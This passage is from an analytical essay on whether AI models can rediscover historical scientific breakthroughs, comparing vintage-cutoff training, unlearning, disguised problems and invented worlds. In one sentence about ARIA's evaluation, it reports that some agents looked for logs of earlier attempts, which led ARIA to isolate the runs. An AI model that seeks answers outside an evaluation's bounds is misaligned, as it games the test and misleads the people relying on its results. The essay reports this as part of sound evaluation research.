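$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected falsehoods}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

The main theorems put a floor and a ceiling on the share of a model's output that consists of discoveries. Leaving out the terms for calibration error and limited data, they are

$$\alpha\,(1-\rho)\,\hat\mu \;\le\; \text{expected share of discoveries} \;\le\; \beta\,\hat\mu,$$

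where $\rho$ is the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With $\hat\mu = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, between 1% and 10% of the output would be discoveries, and each would come with between one and nine falsehoods from the frontier. Both limits rise with the monofact rate.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, with cutoffs in June and August 2024, to predict the formulas of materials. They trained the models on materials from the November 2024 version of a database and tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. A set of elements counted as a monofact if it occurred once in the training set. As the monofact rate went from 0 to 1, the share of materials that one of the models got exactly right within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. Success also rose in a second task, finding the single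 edit to a stretch of DNA that would change its activity in a specified way.

The rise persisted when they held the number of different element sets constant and when they gave the model more time to reason. It disappeared when they trained the model on the same examples three or five times, and this repetition made the model's calibration worse at high monofact rates. This could matter for vintage models, whose developers often repeat scarce training text.

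The dates are fairly good, but a database can add a material years after chemists first described it. The final training stage also used worked explanations written by Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model that may know some of the newer materials. Those explanations covered only training materials, and the trend had appeared before that stage.

The prompt gives the model most of the answer. In one training example, it lists the material's five elements (iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony) and the positions of 36 atoms, but not which element each atom is. There are $\binom{35}{4} = 52{,}360$ ways to divide 36 atoms among five elements, and the model has to pick the right one, $\text{MnFe}_3\text{Sb}_2(\text{PO}_4)_6$. The rules of chemical bonding eliminate most of the others.

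The rising scores also fit the theory only partly. According to the theorems, more monofacts should lead a model to produce more unseen statements, some of them true. That happened with held-out materials from the 2024 database, where discoveries and falsehoods both increased. On the new materials, 98–99% of the answers were unseen formulas whatever the monofact rate, so the gain came entirely from more of those answers being correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the old and new materials. A simpler explanation may be that training on many element sets that appear only once prepares a model well for a test in which 72% of the materials have element sets absent from the training data.

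The theory is also of little use for relativity. It assumes a fixed list of possible statements, some already plausible given the data. An unlisted formula for a known set of elements fits that assumption well, but the idea that time depends on the observer was hardly a plausible addition to the physics of 1901. Nobody knows how to estimate $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real science, either.

### How big are the discoveries?

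Every result the models reached in these tests is a next step. The chemistry hypotheses and the two-parent insights are combinations by design, and the new materials are entries in a known table. The co-scientist's answer is the most interesting because it removed a mistaken restriction, but it kept the existing ideas of shells, tails and hosts. Station's agents often recovered the findings closest to the question and missed deeper ones. For example, they never found that the game-playing network plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

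The tests could hardly have shown anything else, because a benchmark that supplies the ingredients can only measure how well a model combines them. A short window is also unlikely to contain a new principle. If a field produces one every 20 years on average, a one-year window has about a 5% chance of including one, and the field may take much longer than a year to recognise it.

Models have produced much bigger results outside these benchmarks. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention two from 2026: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5, and a fluid flow for which the Navier–Stokes equations break down in finite time. The answers could not have leaked into the training data, because nobody had them yet. But people chose both problems, since mathematicians had posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939 and the Navier–Stokes question was one of the Millennium Prize problems.

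## Can the test be run on a model that already knows the answer?

Models trained only on old text are much weaker than the best modern ones, so some researchers have tried to get a strong model to solve a problem without using the answer it already knows. They have asked it to pretend not to know the answer, trained it to forget the answer, disguised the problem, or set the problem in an invented world with its own laws.

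### Pretending

The simplest method is to tell the model that its knowledge ends on a given date, such as 31 December 2020. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three kinds of question. On direct questions about something that had changed, such as who was president, the models answered as of the pretended date about 82.5% of the time. On questions about words that had changed their meaning, they did so about 70% of the time.

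The third kind of question depended on a later event without mentioning it. For example, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after the cutoff. The models got only about 19% of these questions right. A test on relativity would mostly run into this problem. A model instructed to answer as if it were 1900 can easily avoid mentioning Einstein, but its answers may still cast doubt on the aether or treat the speed of light as the important puzzle.

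It isn't clear whether long reasoning makes it easier or harder for a model to ignore what it knows from after its assigned cutoff. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, passed about 70% of the indirect questions, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. But in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the instruction for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, lowered its score on a stricter version of the indirect questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the reasoning led the model to recall later events. Their best prompt for GPT-4o, which had the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates, raised the score to 66.4%. The model still failed about one in three multiple-choice questions, and deriving relativity would take pages of reasoning.

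Asai and colleagues also told a Llama model to pretend its knowledge ended zero to nine years before each of 900 historical events, and asked whether the event had ever happened. With the best prompt, the model answered "no" 89.5% of the time. But "no" was the right answer to every question, so a model that always said "no" would have scored 100%.

A model pretending to be from the past also has to get the period's style and attitudes right. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They then used another model to guess when the continuations were published. Its guesses for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one didn't help. GPT-1914, a small model they trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, matched the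 real passages closely, although its writing was less coherent.

They also trained GPT-4o-mini further on about 200 period passages. Experts then saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a real book. They picked it 56% of the time and the retrained model's answer 30% of the time. Without this training, up to 20% of the models' answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that *x*", which only someone who knows *x* could write.

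Prompted models have since become much better at this. In the *Chronologic* benchmark, from Underwood's group, models write short passages as a particular kind of author at a particular date. Real period passages average about 90 on its scale.

| Model | Score for writing passages | Average error in apparent date (years) |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 32.9 | 12.6 too late |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 79.1 too late |
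| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 44.0 | 27.5 too late |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 71.7 | 6.6 too late |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 71.4 | 4.0 too late |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 96.1 on the knowledge questions. Some of these were about facts that nobody knew at the time, and the right response was to decline to answer. The benchmark's creators still call the models' writing pastiche, with misplaced "thees" and "thous" and overly pious female characters. They suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may be models that reflect on their own anachronisms, rather than models kept ignorant of later history.

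That may well be right for historians, but it doesn't help a discovery test. A model that knows exactly what physicists didn't know in 1904 also knows what they found out next. The instruction is also self-defeating, because a perfect impression of a typical physicist of 1904 would not discover relativity. A model that produces the theory may have remembered it, and one that doesn't may just be imitating the physicist well.

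### Forgetting

In *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025), Robert Yang, an independent researcher, proposed removing the answer from the model. Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it no longer holds a chosen piece of knowledge. Developers usually want this for private data, copyrighted text or dangerous instructions. In its simplest form, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

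$$-L_{\text{target}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{other}}(\theta),$$

where each $L$ measures how badly the model predicts a set of texts. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting text about the target. The second term, with a weight $\lambda$, keeps it good at everything else.

Yang would remove a scientific result from a model and then ask the model to derive it again from permitted axioms and tools. A proof checker or test cases would mark the answer. Removing the result alone wouldn't be enough, so Yang would also remove its "forget-closure", which includes every paraphrase, supporting lemma and chain of reasoning that leads back to it.

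A small example shows how much that covers. Suppose the target is the formula for adding up the first $n$ whole numbers:

$$S = 1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

A model that has lost this formula could recover it from the fact that the first $n$ odd numbers sum to $n^2$. The $k$th odd number is $2k-1$, so their sum is also $2S - n$, which gives $S = (n^2+n)/2$. The model could also use the number of handshakes among $n+1$ people, which is $n(n+1)/2$. The first person shakes $n$ hands, the second shakes $n-1$ new ones, and so on down to 1, so the total is $S$. Testers would have to remove both facts, along with the general rule for summing evenly spaced numbers and the story of the young Gauss adding the numbers from 1 to 100.

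But the formula also follows from ordinary algebra. Since $(k+1)^2 - k^2 = 2k+1$, adding up both sides for every $k$ from 1 to $n$ gives

$$(n+1)^2 - 1 = 2S + n,$$

and rearranging this gives $S$. The model is supposed to keep its algebra, so testers can't remove every chain of reasoning that leads to the target. If they did, the model would have no way to derive it. Somebody has to decide which routes count as giving the answer away, and the difficulty of the test depends on that decision. For special relativity, the closure would include satellite navigation, particle accelerators, nuclear energy and much of modern electromagnetism. What remained might not look much like the physics of 1904.

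Yang's paper proposes an experiment but does not run it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a version of it on 20 well-known algorithms, using two models with 4 billion parameters and one with 12 billion. They asked each model about the target algorithm and rewarded readable answers that an LLM judge said revealed nothing about it. They then gave the model a programming problem whose time limit required an algorithm as fast as the target. The model could run code, and after a failed attempt it criticised its own work and tried again. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm, spread over eight versions of the problem.

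Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any of the three models. The table shows some results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one of the smaller models.

| Algorithm | What it does | Test questions that revealed nothing | Solved without a hint | With a general hint | With step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | Compresses text | 98.3% | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | Finds shortest routes | 72.1% | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
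| Moore vote | Finds the majority item in a list | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Finds a word in a text | 95.0% | 0% | 15.6% | 56.2% |
| Strassen | Multiplies tables of numbers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Average of all 20 | | 96.0% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |

Yang had suggested Knuth–Morris–Pratt as a pilot, and no model found it without a hint. The models mostly recovered the easier algorithms, but none found the Moore vote, even though it fits in a few lines of code. It keeps one candidate and a counter, adds 1 when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts 1 when it doesn't, and takes a new candidate when the counter reaches zero.

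The model recovered Huffman coding, one of the seven targets Yin proposed, in nearly every attempt. It may have reinvented the algorithm, or it may have drawn on a common programming exercise about joining ropes of different lengths with the least total effort. The standard solution is to keep joining the two shortest ropes, which is also the core of Huffman's algorithm. A model that had lost the algorithm but not the exercise would still know most of the answer.

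Zhao and colleagues treat these success rates as an approximate upper limit on what a model could do if it had never seen the algorithm, since any leftover memory can only help. This assumes that unlearning doesn't damage the model in other ways, but it does to some extent. Their largest model, Gemma-4-12B, scored 82.2% on a mathematics competition before unlearning and 68.0% on average afterwards. Its score fell to 45.6% when it unlearned how to reverse the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a rearrangement of text used in compression, so its failure to find that algorithm is weak evidence about its inventiveness. Qwen3-4B-Thinking provides better evidence, because its mathematics score fell only 2.4 points after it unlearned the same algorithm. It found the algorithm only when given detailed hints, and then every time, so it could follow the idea but not come up with it.

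In another experiment, the researchers left the models' knowledge intact but stopped them from writing the algorithm's name. Success rates fell by 23 percentage points on average across four models. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the models rely on memory, since the name helps them retrieve the algorithm. It also means a model can fail because something is blocking its recall, even though it still has the knowledge.

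Current methods give little assurance that unlearned knowledge is gone. The reward in this experiment depended only on what the model wrote, so a model could earn it by leaving the knowledge out of its answers. After unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still revealed it in more than a quarter of test questions. Yang cites work by Bruce Lee and colleagues showing that a little extra training or prompting can bring back supposedly forgotten content, and other studies in which models rebuilt a removed fact from related ones. A model that succeeds after unlearning may therefore have remembered the answer. A failure is more informative, as long as the model can still do the work when given a hint.

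### Disguise

Testers can also leave the model unchanged and reword the problem so that the model doesn't recognise it. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues initially proposed turning landmark discoveries into conceptual puzzles without their technical vocabulary, but the results they later published are for recent AI research.

The full *AInstein* paper (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,214 papers accepted by the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. A language model turned each paper's abstract into a statement of the problem that left out the solution. The model under test then proposed a method and revised it in response to criticism from itself and a second model. An LLM judge considered the proposals of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, feasible and complete for 70–79% of the problems. Its proposals matched the published solution, which is the measure of rediscovery,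 for only 14–19% of the problems.

One match was on how to store hierarchical data in a type of network that recalls stored patterns. Two models independently proposed moving the network into curved, hyperbolic space, as the paper had done. The models missed a solution that required an analogy from another field. That paper had borrowed a technique from processor design to speed up AI agents, in which a chip starts on the likely next step before it is clear whether that step is needed. The models instead suggested routine improvements such as saving earlier results.

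Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving problems rather than recalling solutions, because they often succeeded but rarely proposed the paper's solution. The low match rate is reasonable evidence against widespread recall. The high success rate is less convincing, because nobody built or tested the proposals, and changing the judge raised one configuration's score from 74% to 84%. In a blind comparison on newer papers, 20 experts preferred the models' proposals to the published solutions in 73.5% of decided cases when asked which better solved the problem. But the experts often disagreed with one another, and an untested proposal can look better than a published method because nobody has had to make it work.

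The models may also have seen some of the papers as preprints, since GPT-OSS-120B's training data ran to June 2024. Landmark discoveries would be far harder to disguise, because a model has read about them thousands of times and may recognise the structure of the problem without any of the words. Suppose testers reduce special relativity to a puzzle about two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and ask how to mix them so that $p^2 - q^2$ stays the same. One family of answers is

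$$p' = \frac{p - kq}{\sqrt{1-k^2}}, \qquad q' = \frac{q - kp}{\sqrt{1-k^2}},$$

for any $k$ between $-1$ and 1. The physics is gone, but the square-root factor that makes relativity recognisable under any names is back. The puzzle also gives away too much, since it tells the model which quantity stays the same.

A model can also recognise a problem from its numbers. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha designed a version of the Kepler test with clean simulated data and no mention of orbits, using two planets at distances like those of Earth and Mars. Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the sun as Earth and takes 1.88 times as long to go round it. A model might well recognise those ratios, so invented distances would be safer.

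### Invented worlds

A model can't remember laws that somebody has just made up. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, used this principle to build five virtual worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes testing the worlds with an AI system called Albert, which is unrelated to the particle-physics system of the same name. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to try, and a third runs the experiment on simulated instruments. Albert has up to 24 hours to submit a theory.

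With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. It found no more than three rules in any of the other worlds with either model. If every world has exactly five rules, Albert found at most 18 of 25 with GPT-5.5. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and both models are now out of date, so newer ones would probably do better.

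ARIA's scoring is generous because it counts only the best of a model's three runs in each world and doesn't penalise wrong rules. A model that fully solves a world in one run out of three, on average, would get full marks for it about 70% of the time. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA isolated the runs from one another. It keeps the rules secret so they don't end up in future training data. It also raises the concern that worlds built with help from AI models might favour those models.

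Still, this is good evidence that current models can find laws they haven't read about, at least when the laws are simple enough to program. The worlds don't test whether a model can choose a problem, because Albert starts out knowing that there are hidden laws to find. Each world also has only three to six instruments, which narrows down what is worth measuring.

Researchers can also change a single familiar law, so that remembering the textbook leads the model astray. *Gravity-Bench-v1* (2025) contains simulated pairs of stars, some of which obey an altered law of gravity, and allows an agent up to 100 observations. Suppose the force falls with distance as $1/r^{2+\alpha}$ instead of $1/r^2$. For circular orbits, Kepler's third law then changes from $T^2 \propto r^3$ to

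$$T^2 \propto r^{3+\alpha},$$

where $T$ is the time taken for one orbit. An agent that recites Kepler gets the wrong answer. But the task tells the agent that gravity is different and asks by how much, so it has to measure a number rather than suspect that Newton was wrong.

### Learning from data alone

The orbital-mechanics experiment that Mullainathan worked on goes further, because its model never read any text. Vafa, Chang and colleagues presented it in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* at a machine-learning conference in July 2025. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's force predictions.

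The five formulas, one for each sample of solar systems, were all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses, and three of the five didn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

The comparison may be a little unfair. The force on a planet, $GMm/r^2$, depends on the planet's mass $m$, but its acceleration, $GM/r^2$, depends only on the sun's mass $M$ and the distance $r$. So a network that sees only positions could learn $m$ only from the slight wobble the planet causes in the sun. The researchers rounded positions to steps of about 0.014 times the earth-sun distance, and even Jupiter moves the sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. This might explain poor estimates of the force, but it doesn't explain why most of the formulas left out distance.

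In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the network to Kepler, whose model also predicted orbits well. Newton's ideas worked on new tasks too. This network's training rewarded only accurate predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would fail if asked to look for a law. Vafa and colleagues note that in 2023 another team did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, using a network with his laws of motion built in.

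Yin's tests also withhold human writing from the AI, but the tools would reveal some of the knowledge it contains. The agent must work out the equation of a vibrating string without knowing any calculus, yet it may use SymPy, a mathematics program with a command for differentiation. For the sun-centred solar system, it gets positions from AstroPy, an astronomy library that includes coordinate systems with "heliocentric" in their names. The test for the laws of motion has a different problem, because it uses Minecraft, where the physics is unrealistic. Yin's sample code places a stone block in mid-air and checks its position a second later. The block doesn't fall, and moving objects in the game slow down by themselves, so a careful agent would conclude that the law of inertia is false.

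Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has a more general objection to this kind of test. In the 1980s, people credited the BACON program with rediscovering Kepler's laws. Collins replies in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted those laws, and that someone else had collected the data and separated them from the noise. He accepts that computers can make new discoveries in such closed spaces, including some that people couldn't make.

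Kepler's work supports the objection. He had to work out distances from Tycho Brahe's sightings of Mars, which were made from a moving earth. He abandoned a promising orbit because it disagreed with Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the moon's apparent width. He had to decide that the theory was wrong, not the observations. Testers can add random errors to a simulation, but they still choose what the agent can measure. A model trained on old text at least has to deal with bad measurements and mistaken theories.

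| Substitute | What it controls | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Open references to later knowledge | The model still has the answer, and playing the part well may mean failing |
| Forgetting | Most direct recall of the target | Certainty that the knowledge is gone, and some of the model's general ability |
| Disguise | Clues from names and technical terms | Protection against a model that recognises the structure or the numbers |
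| Invented worlds | Memory of the particular laws | Comparison with a historical discovery, messy evidence and the choice of what to measure |

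## What would a success show?

Suppose a model with a 1906 cutoff produced general relativity, its training text didn't contain the theory, and nobody steered it through the prompt or the grading. A language model is a procedure applied to a body of text, so the physics of 1906 plus that procedure would have been enough to reach the theory. One such case would prove that this is possible, however often the model failed on other attempts.

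Such a pass would refute several strong claims about the limits of language models. Zahavy argues that they are "structurally incapable" of the leap from observations to new premises. Wolf calls what they do "manifold filling", or filling the gaps between things people already know. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) calls a language model "a retrospective statistical interpolator, not a prospective causal engine". It derives limits on the model from the support of its training data, which is the set of points with a probability above zero in that data.

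Someone who believes that models can only interpolate could reply that relativity filled a gap between things already known. Taken literally, a model goes beyond its training examples whenever it writes a new sentence, so the claim depends on how far from those examples still counts as interpolation. If discovering relativity counts, then saying that models can only interpolate rules out little that anyone cares about.

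AI models can already do more than repeat what somebody has written. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it still drew on ideas from the mathematical literature.

Models are also now very good at derivation. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes 50 problems that the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues collected from physicists' unpublished work, each about a day's work for a leading expert. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and found errors in some of the human answers. A pass that needed only derivation from premises in the prompt would therefore show little that is new. A clean pass would show something new,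 because the model would have supplied the principle itself.

### How much a pass should count

Real tests are never perfectly clean, so a pass has to be weighed against the other ways it could have happened. Bayes' rule does this with a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{able}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unable}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{unable})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{able})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unable})},$$

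where "able" means that the system can originate theories. Let $p$ be the chance that an able system invents this particular theory during the test, and $q$ the chance that any system passes through a leak, a hint or luck. An able system can pass either way, so the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{p + q - pq}{q}.$$

The table compares two tests using invented numbers. In the tight test, the testers search the whole training corpus for the idea, take their questions from documents of the period, set the pass mark beforehand and accept only one answer. In the loose test, they filter the corpus by keyword, tell the model which assumptions to doubt and let a lenient judge read many answers.

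| | Tight test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a leak supplies the idea | 0.5% | 20% |
| Chance that a hint supplies it | 0.3% | 25% |
| Chance of a lucky or lenient pass | 0.2% | 17% |
| Chance of at least one of these ($q$) | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that an able system invents it ($p$) | 20% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 21 | 1.2 |
| Belief that the system is able, starting from 10% | 70% | 12% |

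The ratio cannot exceed $1/q$. In the loose test, a pass could at most double the odds, even for a system certain to invent the theory. It would take 17 independent loose passes, with no failures, to match one tight pass. The loose passes probably wouldn't be independent, because tests that use the same corpus are exposed to the same leaks.

Even a small leak of later knowledge into the training data can matter. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether models about the size of GPT-2 could discover the concept of zero in simple arithmetic. None could without seeing examples of it, but training on tens or hundreds of examples improved their performance substantially. Models first trained on ordinary language needed about half as many examples.

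Testers can estimate $q$ by running the test on something that should fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* does this for programs that look for simplified descriptions of physical systems. A common criterion is that a description's current state should predict its future states. A description that replaces every state with zero meets this criterion perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

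On a set of constructed systems, this criterion accepted 47 of 72 worthless descriptions, so its likelihood ratio can't be much above 1.5. The researchers then also required the description to preserve certain measurable quantities. The combined test rejected all 72 worthless descriptions and accepted all 24 genuine ones, which suggests a ratio above 20. But the researchers chose the worthless descriptions themselves, and a better-designed one might pass.

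A Substack essay also titled *The Einstein Test* points out that correct equations don't show whether the system understood them. Testers could check by asking for consequences that weren't part of the original task. For special relativity, they could ask for $E = mc^2$, which Einstein derived in a separate paper a few months after the first. The essay also raises the possibility of a lookup table that pairs old physics with general relativity and would pass without understanding anything. Good controls would exclude this, because the table's entries would have to come from leaked knowledge of general relativity.

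### Was the idea close at hand?

Another objection is that relativity may have been nearly complete already, since other people were approaching it at the same time. This is true of special relativity, and it makes a rediscovery less impressive, but the model would still have done more than repeat what it had read. Every discovery is within reach of whoever makes it, so it is more useful to ask how many capable people had the same material and missed the idea. Djajadikerta notes that Poincaré reached much of Einstein's mathematics but couldn't bring himself to discard the aether. A model that discarded it without prompting would have taken a step that one of the best mathematicians of the period didn't. Testers can also answer the objection by choosing a discovery further from what was known at the time.

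### One right theory among thousands

A system that writes thousands of theories may include the right one without having any reason to prefer it. If each theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the chance that 5,000 of them include at least one right one is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Examiners who know relativity would pick it out of 5,000 manuscripts and record a pass. The physicists of 1906 would have had to check all 5,000, which would take about 96 years at a week each.

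Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that some false theories are unavoidable. Making safer claims reduces errors but leads to incremental science. They give the example of Newton, who also worked on alchemy and looked for hidden prophecies in the Bible. Einstein also had failed theories of gravity before 1915, but only a handful, and he found their faults himself.

Testers should report how many different theories the system produced, how many were wrong, and where the system ranked the right one. They should also report every run. On one of its benchmarks, ARIA makes 50 attempts with each model and configuration to see how the results vary and how the attempts fail.

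Ranking the theories may be harder than writing them. One approach is to prefer the theory $T$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $D$:

$$L(T) + L(D \mid T),$$

where $L(T)$ is the length of the theory and $L(D \mid T)$ is the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. This plausibly favours Einstein over Lorentz, because both theories fitted the known data about equally well and Einstein's needed no aether. But Djajadikerta points out that J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom, with electrons scattered through a ball of positive charge, was also simple and fitted what was known. It soon proved wrong.

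Nobody has a reliable rule for telling, without hindsight, which of several competing theories will succeed. A model that wrote out both Lorentz's theory and Einstein's, chose Einstein's and gave good reasons would deserve more credit than one that only included Einstein's in a long list.

### Anomalies that led nowhere

Testers choose target discoveries because they know the ideas behind them succeeded. A physicist of the time faced many anomalies and couldn't tell which ones required a new theory.

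Astronomers in the 1840s knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. They kept Newton's theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. They later tried the same explanation for Mercury, but it failed because Mercury's orbit required a new theory. A model that always answers that the existing theory is wrong would get Mercury right and Uranus wrong. If one anomaly in 20 calls for a new theory, this model would score 100% on a test made only of famous revolutions but would be right only 5% of the time in practice.

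Experiments can also mislead. In 1906, Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that seemed to contradict special relativity. Einstein kept the theory, and later measurements supported it. A sensible model with a 1906 cutoff might well have rejected special relativity on this evidence and never started work on general relativity.

The remedy is to include cases where the old theory survived or the experiment was wrong, and to give credit for leaving established physics alone. Uranus would be a good case, as would N-rays, a form of radiation that René Blondlot reported in 1903 and that turned out not to exist. A model that passed the Mercury test and also rejected N-rays would have shown some judgement as well as an ability to depart from established theory.

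### Would it happen again?

One pass is also a very small sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, a system that passes its only attempt could have a true success rate as low as 5%. Five passes out of five would raise that lower limit to 55%.

Even this assumes that the targets are alike, but scientific discoveries are of very different kinds. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* compares its own methods, which introduce a new concept when measurements require one, with eight episodes in the history of particle physics. The methods account for only two. One is the neutrino, which physicists proposed because the electrons from certain radioactive decays had a range of energies instead of the single value that theory predicted.

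Four of the others involved no such measurement. For example, theorists introduced the charm quark to cancel certain unwanted reactions in the theory, and experimenters found it later. A system that rediscovered Planck's quantum from measurements of radiation might be no use for this kind of discovery. Passing several tests with very different targets would be much better evidence than passing several with similar ones.

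### From relativity to general intelligence

A pass would not by itself show that a system is an AGI, contrary to Hassabis's remark in The Asia Business Daily that it "would be AGI". If an AGI can do whatever human minds can, including Einstein's, it should be capable of a discovery like relativity, but a system could make that discovery without having the other capabilities.

The strength of this inference depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a general system is to pass than a gifted specialist. If a general system would pass 20% of the time and a system good only at theoretical physics would pass 10% of the time, a pass only doubles the odds that the system is general rather than specialized. Stricter controls on leaks wouldn't help, because the specialist would also be passing without leaked knowledge.

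Hassabis was more careful with Manyika, when he asked for several inventions and an exhaustive search for weaknesses. He said the language models of the time played chess below amateur level, failed to learn new games and did not learn continually, among other weaknesses. A model that discovered relativity and could also learn an unfamiliar game, remember last week's work and do arithmetic reliably would be a serious candidate for AGI. The discovery alone would support only the narrower conclusion that the creative part of his definition is achievable.

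### From old discoveries to new ones

Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that success on a historical test could signal success on new problems. Work on software that finds equations in data offers some precedent for this. BACON was rediscovering scientific laws in the 1970s, and King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that it was important for showing how a machine could carry out part of the discovery process, rather than for the laws themselves. AI Feynman, by Udrescu and Tegmark, later did better than earlier software at the same kind of task.

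Djajadikerta's objection that such systems haven't yet shown they can find new equations seems too strong for the field as a whole. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Scientists Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (2022) reports that they had begun to find unknown relationships in real data, including on how dark matter clusters. But it took decades to get from tidy data sets, arranged to make the patterns stand out, to messy real ones. The early rediscoveries were some evidence that new laws would follow, but not that they would follow by 1985.

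Results from language models also suggest caution. *InquiTree* found that all the models it tested except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their knowledge cutoffs than on earlier ones. The newer papers may also have been harder, but some of the models' success on the older papers presumably came from memory, which wouldn't help with a new problem. A clean historical test would remove that advantage.

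Other differences would remain. In a historical test, the researchers know that the problem has a solution and that the evidence available at the time was enough to find it. An open problem today may have no solution, or may need evidence that nobody has yet. On the other hand, a vintage model is trained on far less text and with far less computing power than a modern one. If it still passed, the same method applied to everything known today might do considerably better.

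To justify the step, researchers would need to show that historical scores predict new discoveries. They could test a range of systems on old breakthroughs, give the same systems open problems, and check years later whether the high scorers had done better. Work on open problems is hard to grade. Raju told Kagan-Kans that you can keep asking models about open research, but that this is "not an evaluation."

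### Would rediscovering the transformer show that AI can find its successor?

The same questions apply to AI research. Hassabis told Manyika that reaching AGI might still require a few breakthroughs "on the level of transformers". If AI systems could make these breakthroughs, progress might depend much less on human researchers. One example of success would be a model with a cutoff at the end of 2016 reinventing the transformer.

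Rediscovering the transformer would mostly show that it was within reach, since attention was already in use. The result would still matter, because many advances in AI are small extensions of published work. A system that could reliably produce such extensions would be very useful for research, and it could check many of its ideas by running them.

The choice of target makes the system look better here as well. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a fast and accurate translation system built on convolutions, which process a text through small sliding windows. A model with a 2016 cutoff that proposed this design would have made an excellent suggestion by the standards of the day. Examiners looking for the transformer would mark it wrong because they know which design companies later scaled up.

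For predicting the pace of AI research, the cost of finding each good idea matters more than whether the system found it through insight or blind search. Suppose one proposal in 2,000 is as good as the transformer. If a $500 experiment is enough to test each proposal, finding the good one costs about $1 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. If its advantage appears only in training runs that cost $1 million each, the cost rises to $2 billion.

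The transformer's value was visible in small-scale translation experiments, so rediscovering it would be evidence that AI can find ideas that show their value in small experiments. It would be much weaker evidence that AI could find a successor that looks unpromising until it is trained at large scale. For that, researchers would want to see the system choose among its own proposals in advance, with a record of those that were rejected or failed, and then see the chosen ones work in large training runs.

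## What does a failure show?

One failure shows little, because even a system that can originate theories would often miss any particular one. Let $p$ again be the chance that an able system invents the theory during the test, and $q$ the chance that any system passes through a leak, a hint or luck. A failure multiplies the odds that the system is able by

$$\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{able})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{unable})} = \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{1-q} = 1-p.$$

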